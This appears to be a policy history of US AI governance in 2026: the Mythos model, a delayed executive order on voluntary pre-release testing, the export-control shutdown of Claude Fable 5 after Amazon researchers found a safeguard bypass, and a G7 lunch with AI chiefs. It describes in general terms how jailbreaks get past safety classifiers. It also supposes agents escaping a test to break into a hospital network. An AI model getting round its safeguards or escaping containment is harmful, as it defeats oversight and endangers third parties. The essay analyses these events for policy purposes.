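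The channel's most likely use is to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the break-in would look a lot like American hacking to Beijing. A prompt call could help, but only if the American government knew about the break-in. It might not know, because the company would usually find out first, and the companies have no announced role in the arrangement.

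Xi and Trump also differ in how much they want from it. At the September summit Xi said AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). A few days later, after meeting American AI company chiefs, Trump told reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). Still, before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit he said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

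## Washington in spring 2026: the Mythos model and the delayed executive order

Trump had given much the same reason on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an order on testing AI models a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that America was "leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. Twelve days later he signed almost the same text. Officials and executives leaked so much in between that outsiders can follow the case nearly call by call.

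### Trump's circle before Mythos

Until spring 2026, Trump took most of his advice on AI from people who thought fear of AI was a bigger problem than AI itself. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm, worked alongside him. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* calls the two men key architects of the administration's AI agenda.

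Sacks gave up the post in late March 2026 but became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists its first 13 members, including Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. The only university scientist is the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and two were chief executives, according to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026). The White House promised to add more members, but nobody on the first list studied the dangers of AI for a living or came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

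The council as a body plays no part in any account of what followed, but nearly all of them include two of its members, Sacks and Zuckerberg, because Trump spoke to them by phone.

Sacks had set out his case in an August 2025 post on X, which Lichtenberg (2025) describes in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*. "The Doomer narratives were wrong", Sacks wrote. Doomers, people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, had predicted that one model would start improving itself and leave the rest behind. Sacks argued that five American companies instead kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability. He added that open models offered 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, which made it harder for any company to dominate. He also said that people still had to give the models context, prompt them and check their work, and that the models were "still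 at zero" at setting their own objectives.

He also made the political argument that the United States was in a race with China and that regulation would make it lose. In late May 2026 he was still calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*.

Sacks was right that the companies stayed close together, which is a decent answer to the fear that one firm or one machine will take over the world. But it may strengthen the fear that models will help criminals, since an ability that appears in one company's model will probably appear in its rivals' models within months and in free downloads soon after. The argument about China depends on how many months of its lead America would lose under a given rule, and Sacks doesn't seem to have offered a figure.

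### What Anthropic reported, and who listened

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release. Anthropic reported that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Logan Graham, who heads the company's red team, said it could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the code to exploit them. The company's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

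More than 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic wouldn't describe them. The public had to take nearly all of the claim on trust from a company that benefits from looking formidable. But software makers can quickly confirm flaws reported to them, and Britain's testing institute soon had its own results, which supported part of the claim.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that hackers could use such a tool to break into the financial system. He and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the big Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it, as Newsday (2026) reports. Bessent then took the problem to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. She is a political strategist who had seldom dealt with AI policy, but she was receptive to his worry about the banks. Sacks had spent a year rebutting the doomers, but very little of his rebuttal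 applied to this worry, which did not depend on any view about superintelligence.

### The meeting of 17 April

Wiles and Bessent met Dario Amodei at the White House on 17 April, even though the government was fighting his company in court. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses", and Amodei had insisted on ruling out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and on 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. A judge blocked the blacklisting on 26 March, but two weeks later an appeals court let the Pentagon's blacklist go ahead while the case continued, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026).

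Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Trump adviser as saying that the matter had gone up to Wiles so that she could "hear Dario out" and work out which of the claims were nonsense. Wiles could not check a claim about software flaws herself, so she had to judge how credible he and whoever vouched for him were. Both sides agreed to keep the Pentagon quarrel separate and afterwards described the talk as productive. One official complained that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government" and was succeeding. That was probably true and a good reason to get a second opinion on the model, but it did not show whether the flaws existed.

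Reporters asked Trump that day whether Anthropic had had a meeting at the White House. He answered "Who?" and then "I have no idea", according to the Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026). He was in the middle of questions about Iran and may not have wanted to discuss a company he had blacklisted. If his answer was sincere, his chief of staff and treasury secretary were negotiating with Anthropic without his knowledge, and the news about Mythos had reached them but not him.

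### The draft and its supporters

By early May the White House was discussing several ways to test AI models. The office of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was working on a plan for the Pentagon to check models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites one source who said this work had begun before Mythos, so Anthropic's announcement may have sped up the policy more than caused it. Kevin Hassett, who runs the National Economic Council, suggested approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

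IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* summarises a Politico report in which anonymous officials described three camps. Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos in case foreign enemies turned them into weapons. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models. Hegseth's department was therefore punishing Anthropic for restricting military use of its models while asking for more restrictions on everybody else.

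Departments also competed to lead the testing. Commerce wanted its testing body, CAISI, to stay in charge, the intelligence agencies wanted the role for themselves, and Bessent's Treasury was already running much of the response, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

The resulting draft was close to what Wiles and Bessent wanted. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners, and officials would use the time to find weaknesses and prepare defences. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support. The arrangement would have added little burden, since both already gave models to CAISI. The White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies, and had not given the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost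 as capable. Anthropic would therefore also have benefited from replacing the unwritten procedure it alone faced with a written one for everyone.

Some of Trump's most loyal supporters thought the draft too weak. More than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First, urging him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. The day after the cancelled signing, the Future of Life Institute, which had written the 2023 pause letter, published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release and 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. The Institute campaigns for such rules and chose the questions, but different wording would probably still have produced majorities in favour.

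### The calls of 20 and 21 May

In the week of the planned signing, Cairncross, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the staff secretary Will Scharf took Sacks through the draft. He told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter window. According to a Washington Post report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), officials were still arguing late on Wednesday 20 May about how burdensome the order would be, and Sacks went to Trump directly. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* and Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* both cite Politico, but the first puts his intervention on Wednesday night and the second on Thursday morning. He may well have spoken to Trump twice. By then some executives were on their way to Washington for the ceremony.

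Elon Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are much less certain. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* credited them and Sacks with persuading the White House to delay the order, helped by allies in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that all three spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that Trump called him only after declining to sign, and that he still didn't know what was in the order. Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's call. The Post's chronology partly supports them, because it places both calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters about the postponement. The evidence that Sacks changed Trump's mind is good, but Musk and Zuckerberg may only have confirmed a decision Trump had already made.

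Politico also reported that several chief executives couldn't attend and were sending deputies, which might have spoiled the occasion for Trump. Their absence could explain a new date but not the reasons he gave in public.

Sacks told Trump that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice, because companies would feel they needed the government's approval to release anything. He argued that reviews would slow innovation and let China win the AI race, that they would delay small updates to existing models, and that a later president could abuse them. The officials who had written the draft replied that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates wouldn't wait for a review, and that the order wouldn't bind a later president anyway. Some officials warned that without a review, China could turn new American models against the United States.

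The officials had the stronger argument about later presidents, since Trump himself had scrapped Biden's order on his first day back in office. Sacks's point about compulsion was stronger. The draft ruled out licensing only under that section, and the government has other ways to put pressure on a company. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Sacks had foreseen that Washington might start telling companies what they could release, but he had worried about the order rather than export controls.

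No argument that Sacks is reported to have made disputed what Mythos could do. Trump's reasons didn't either. "I really thought that could have been a blocker", he said of the order. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". (Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the second remark to Sacks, but the source was anonymous.)

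### Two texts, clause by clause

Wiles took charge of reviving the order, with Bessent and Cairncross. Leading AI companies warned officials that more powerful models were coming and that an order couldn't wait indefinitely. On Monday 1 June senior officials met at the White House, with Sacks on the phone. Trump thought the industry would accept 30 days and approved the order that night, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

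The leaked draft and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) compare as follows.

| Clause | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1, purpose | Credits America's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" | Same |
| Section 2, defences | Agencies strengthen their own cyber-defences; Treasury forms a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws | Same |
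| Section 3, who is consulted | Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Commerce secretary, through that director |
| Section 3(a), threshold | Classified benchmarks of cyber abilities; the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models" | Same |
| Section 3(b), access | Developers may give the government access for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days |
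| Section 3(b), partners | Government and developers together choose who gets early access | Same |
| Section 3(c), licensing | Creates no power to require licences, preclearance or permits | Same |
| Section 4, crime | Attorney general gives priority to prosecuting AI-assisted hacking | Same |

Section 5 is legal boilerplate in both versions. The text that Trump refused to sign already included the ban on licensing and the NSA's role, so neither appears to be a concession to Sacks.

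Even the main change is smaller than it looks, because "up to 90 days" already allowed a company to offer 14 days, the figure some in the industry wanted, or none at all. The number still matters because it shows what officials expect, and a company that offered only 14 days might have felt some pressure to explain why.

The window also ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public, so officials could have a longer head start over ordinary users than the 30 days most newspapers reported.

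Trump's order has a better trigger than Biden's computation threshold, because the NSA will measure what a model can do. But the benchmarks are classified, so neither the public nor a rival company can tell whether the agency applies them fairly. They also cover only cyber-attacks, not the biological weapons and loss of control that Biden's order included.

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent" that a government could use against a company it was in a dispute with, such as Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. These objections are compatible, since an order can be too weak to stop a dangerous model and still vague enough for a government to use against an unpopular company.

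### Why Trump signed in June

Mythos led to the executive order. Trump's officials had spent more than a year removing rules on AI, but within weeks of the model's announcement two of his most powerful subordinates were writing a new one. Mythos doesn't explain why Trump refused the order on 21 May and agreed to it on 2 June, because nobody learned anything important about the model in those twelve days.

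Personal access explains more of the delay. Sacks no longer had a full-time post, yet he undid weeks of negotiation between departments in one night. The 60 signatories had a more popular position, but their published letter had no visible effect. But Wiles had daily access too, and she outlasted Sacks. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to JD Vance, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

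Sacks lost less than that suggests. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that most of the large developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, so the order mostly extended an existing practice to more agencies. Neither text included the compulsory testing that Bannon's group wanted. On the day of the signing, the White House insisted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The people arguing over the order seem to have accepted that it needed the industry's consent, and it took them twelve days to settle how many days of voluntary access the industry would tolerate.

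The companies' interests differed, but Stigler's theory doesn't fit this order any better than it fitted Biden's, because Anthropic and OpenAI supported a scheme that would apply first to their own best models. They probably saw some government involvement as unavoidable after Mythos and preferred a mild, written version. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies were also building advanced models, and if either man objected, the reports don't show that he had any evidence the White House lacked about the danger.

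Computer security expertise played surprisingly little part in these events. Wiles and Cairncross came from Republican politics, and Treasury, which got the clearinghouse, has no obvious skill in fixing software. Cairncross came to think Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow.

### The August framework

Trump's order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to produce the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. On Monday 3 August the administration announced that it had met the deadline. According to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, the administration did not publish the framework, name the people who had seen it or give a date for its first use. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft in late July and sent edits. The White House told Politico that it was talking to "many more" companies,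 and on 4 August it held a closed meeting with the AI firms.

Asking the companies to comment was sensible, because a voluntary scheme depends on their taking part. But the only outsiders known to have commented on the tests were the companies whose models would be tested. Because the benchmarks and the framework are secret, critics can't tell whether the edits weakened anything.

Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote to the administration before the meeting to complain about its "unpredictable approach". They asked what standards it used to judge a model a national security risk, which agencies decided, and what a company could do if it disagreed. The June order had at least given the decision on cyber abilities to the director of the NSA.

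## June 2026: how one executive's warning took two models offline

Trump's order of 2 June let AI companies decide whether to show the government their models before release. Anthropic showed officials its next model, Claude Fable 5, before releasing it on 9 June. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers could get round the model's safeguards, and the next day the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw it. Most of the known technical checking came after the withdrawal.

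### Tuesday to Friday

Anthropic released two versions of the same model that Tuesday. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme through which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for everybody, with extra safeguards to stop it from helping with cyber-attacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse, and a universal one would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities together.)

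Accounts differ on whether the government explicitly approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that, according to a source close to Anthropic, officials had known the release date and not objected. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had explicitly approved the release.

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a way of wording requests that got the model to point out software flaws it should have declined to look for, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had a previously scheduled call with the White House about another matter. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that he brought up the finding and that officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and also said he was worried about the cyber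 abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but Axios didn't name them. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that one source told Politico the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

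At 1 p.m. on Friday, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". A source at the company said the officials gave no details. The officials say they had already spent hours asking the company to act. One complained to FOX Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

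Amodei argued on the phone that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national, anywhere in the world, from using either model without a licence. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that this meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

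### What Trump did

Lutnick had first called Amodei that day at Trump's direction, a US official told Axios. Trump therefore took part in the decision before the letter went out, as well as defending it afterwards. Public accounts don't describe the briefing he received or mention anyone who put Anthropic's case to him beforehand.

Asked a week later whether he saw Anthropic as a threat to national security, Trump told Axios (2026), "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He said that "a competitor and a part owner" had turned the company in, and that Amodei had since "responded very responsibly". By then he had met Amodei at the G7 summit and found him "nice" and "smart". Trump seems to have judged the people involved, relying on who was complaining and how the accused behaved, as the theory of credibility would predict of a leader who can't assess the finding himself.

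In May Trump had balked at asking companies for up to 90 days of voluntary testing. Three weeks later his officials gave one of them, Anthropic, 90 minutes. The general case for worrying about AI and hacking had hardly changed, but a chief executive whom officials trusted had brought them a specific finding about a company that many of them already disliked. Sacks, who had warned Trump in May against government control of releases, now defended the shutdown. He wrote that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the problem. Anthropic denies that it refused.

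### How a ban on foreigners became a shutdown

Export controls usually concern things that leave the country, such as missile parts or advanced chips. American rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals, but a French engineer in San Francisco on a work visa does.

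Lutnick's letter applied both kinds of control to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve a customer in London, a Canadian student in Boston or many of its own researchers. The letter took effect at once, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only sure way to comply was to cut off everyone, including Americans. With a month's notice, it could perhaps have asked users for passports instead.

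The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule covers the release of technology, which has traditionally meant something like handing over source code. Fable 5's users get answers but never see the model's weights. The government could reply that a rival might copy the model by training its own on a huge number of those answers, a practice Anthropic often complains about. But the same rules don't treat releasing a finished program as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously work out the source code from it. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's case that export controls have always reached intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is just the kind of thing they exist to govern. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the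 order on 23 June.

Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in a short list of countries. He feared that such users in China or Russia could get the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But his order also covered Britons and Canadians. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, an expert who favours export controls on advanced AI, said this "was not well thought-out", according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). That is probably fair if the aim was to keep the models from China. But if Lutnick wanted to get a model off the market, as he told Amodei, the broad order achieved that, and no other law gave him an obvious way to do it.

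### The dispute over severity

Officials thought the bypass had unlocked dangerous abilities. FOX Business reported, in line with their account, that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic denied this.

The company's case depends on how its safeguards work. Small AI systems called classifiers screen each conversation and block requests that look like help with an attack. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider than ever for Fable 5. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers but reach only material that was blocked as a precaution. Anthropic put Amazon's technique in this minor category, which is less serious than narrow jailbreaks that unlock one harmful ability and far less serious than universal ones.

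Anthropic then tested the claim by giving the same work to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

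This is good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not dangerous in itself, even though it comes from the company with the most to gain. It is weaker evidence about what the same technique might have obtained from a harder target. Officials could have settled that question by showing something Fable 5 produced through the bypass that weaker models couldn't match, but nobody has published such an example. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models.

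Most of the outside specialists who spoke up agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic showed Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She wrote, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that network defenders need to ask. On 14 June more than 100 security specialists, led by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (SC Media).

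The specialists were probably right about the bypass, but their "not uniquely good" claim is harder to accept. UK AISI's tests in May had put a newer version of Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 beats every other model at this work. On 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him that Mythos got into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test (TechSpot). This is Warner's account of a conversation, but officials who had heard something similar from Rudd would have found little reassurance in the specialists' letter.

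Officials didn't answer the specialists' argument in public. They dismissed an outside expert whom Anthropic had enlisted as a "radical Democrat".

Anthropic's own earlier warnings also hurt its credibility. It had been telling Washington since April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and now it was telling the same people that a hole in the safeguards on a Mythos model was minor. Both statements can be true, but the second needed a patient explanation, and the company was giving it over the phone to people who had set a 90-minute deadline. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness".

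### Who had been given Mythos

The government was already considering export controls on Anthropic when it received Amazon's finding. Some weeks earlier, officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to Mythos. Anthropic later told them that about 50 more had access, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for the suspicion.

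Anthropic cut off the company's access. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic says no threat was necessary. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. On this account, Amazon's report was the final trigger. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, whose anonymous sources shifted some responsibility away from Amazon. But Axios also reported the officials' grievance, and the letter's language about foreign military intelligence fits a worry about access at least as well as one about a jailbreak.

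If the White House imposed the controls because of concerns about Chinese access, Anthropic was arguing about the wrong thing on 12 June. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic says the White House did not raise Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls, which would have left the company unable to address that concern.

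### Who checked, and when

Several people, including American and British officials, had examined Fable 5's safeguards before 9 June. Amazon's researchers had found the bypass by 11 June, and Anthropic reviewed their report the next day. It is much less clear whether anyone in the government tested the finding before Lutnick sent his letter.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked him which evaluations the order was based on, who had prepared them, and whether the department had applied the same standard to other models (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for a reply by 26 June.

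Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary in charge of export controls, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. The order "wasn't based on a phone call", he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global (2026)). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He also said the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to sign off on a letter telling one company that it needs a licence.

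Kessler did not say that CAISI had looked at Amazon's finding before the letter went out. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention, but gave no date. Less than a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the ultimatum. CAISI could have repeated Amazon's requests in that time, but it would have struggled to find out what else the technique unlocked. Kessler may be right that the order drew on an earlier assessment of how dangerous Mythos was, but no public evidence shows that CAISI assessed the bypass before the order.

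CAISI's role afterwards is better documented. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, and by Tuesday 16 June the two sides had reached an impasse. Co-founder Tom Brown became more involved in the talks, going through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. Anthropic thought its first changes had dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the NSA disagreed, and the company made more changes.

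The final repair, a new classifier, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view, officials had treated safeguards that were already very good as an emergency. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. This is sensible if the aim is to restrict only the abilities unique to Mythos models, but in that case the blocked technique had never exposed those abilities.

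The public knows CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic, the company CAISI was testing. Days after Trump signed the June order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In April, outsiders could compare Anthropic's claims with UK AISI's published tests, but in June they had only Anthropic's blog and anonymous officials to rely on.

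### Amazon as investor, supplier and rival

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. As a shareholder, Amazon had strong reason not to want a worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's best product that month. Amazon also trains its own models, so it had some interest in seeing Anthropic do badly, though surely a smaller one. It also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud, and might share the blame if criminals used Fable 5 on its servers. These interests conflict, and deliberate sabotage is the least convincing explanation of what Jassy did.

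Anthropic confirmed that the bypass was real and built a classifier to stop it. Amazon had access to the model and the skill to test it, and told Anthropic as well as the government. Most claims about AI that reach a president are less well supported, so the conflict of interest is a reason to check Amazon's report rather than ignore it.

Jassy had told Bessent that all the leading models worried him, but Lutnick acted against only one company. An administration official explained that no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set. That is a reason to worry about Mythos, but Amazon's evidence concerned flaws that other models could also find. The record is weaker on the five other companies that called than on Amazon, because their names are secret and nobody can weigh their motives.

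Officials kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Given what they believed about Mythos, taking it offline for a few days while CAISI repeated the test would have been a defensible precaution. Amazon employees were already joking that their company had "snitched", and Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that companies might now tell the government less about their models' weaknesses.

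### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not meet these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

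Anthropic also offered earlier access to its models, computing power for government tests and a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. It wants to score each jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure. Such a scale would have been useful to Bessent on 11 June, though it will be used to rate the products of the companies drafting it, including Amazon.

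Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although Trump's order of 2 June had not created any power to approve models. By then OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, which Sam Altman said wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't.

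## AI company chiefs with heads of government: the G7, the Security Council and the White House accord

On 17 June 2026, five days after the Commerce Department made Anthropic take its best models offline, Dario Amodei sat next to Emmanuel Macron at lunch in the French Alps. Macron was hosting the annual summit of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies. By the end of September, Amodei had also spoken to the UN Security Council and signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Advisers and ministers usually relay companies' claims to leaders, but at these three meetings the company chiefs spoke for themselves. They also disagreed in public about how dangerous their own products were.

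### Lunch at Évian

The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis came from the leading laboratories. Each G7 country other than the United States also had a smaller company there: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, wanted a global standard to guarantee ownership of models, data and local computing power, which is roughly what Cohere sells.

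Axios' *New global order* describes a photograph of the lunch in which Trump sits between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Altman also held one-to-one meetings with many of the heads of state, the kind they normally hold with each other, and they repeatedly told him they wanted the AI companies to be dependable partners. They had reason to want this, because the American order had cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 the previous Friday. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that the order showed a need to "build out and diversify".

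Reporters couldn't attend the lunch, but Axios confirmed some of what the three men said. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and said no single laboratory should make the decisions. He asked for an international forum that would set testing standards, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" and give countries a place to cooperate. Hassabis wanted a standards body, led by the United States, that would work with other democracies. He thought people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the approach to a period when AI changes the world faster than anyone can predict. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

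These requests suited the companies too. Amodei had just lost his foreign customers for Fable 5, so he had good reason to want the democracies to stay united. Altman also said OpenAI would be "governed by the laws of the United States", so the other six leaders had less responsibility to cede than he implied, although the EU's AI Act does apply to OpenAI in Europe.

Altman was asking for impartial experts, and governments already had some. UK AISI had published its tests of Mythos Preview in April, and Yoshua Bengio's team had released its latest International AI Safety Report in February. Accounts of the lunch don't mention anyone from either group or any other independent scientist. Hassabis has a Nobel Prize for his scientific work, but he also runs one of the companies. The leaders therefore heard about safe deployment from the people selling the models. The leaders were poorly placed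 to challenge them because no G7 leader is an expert on AI and all had "minimal knowledge of recent and breaking developments", according to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026).

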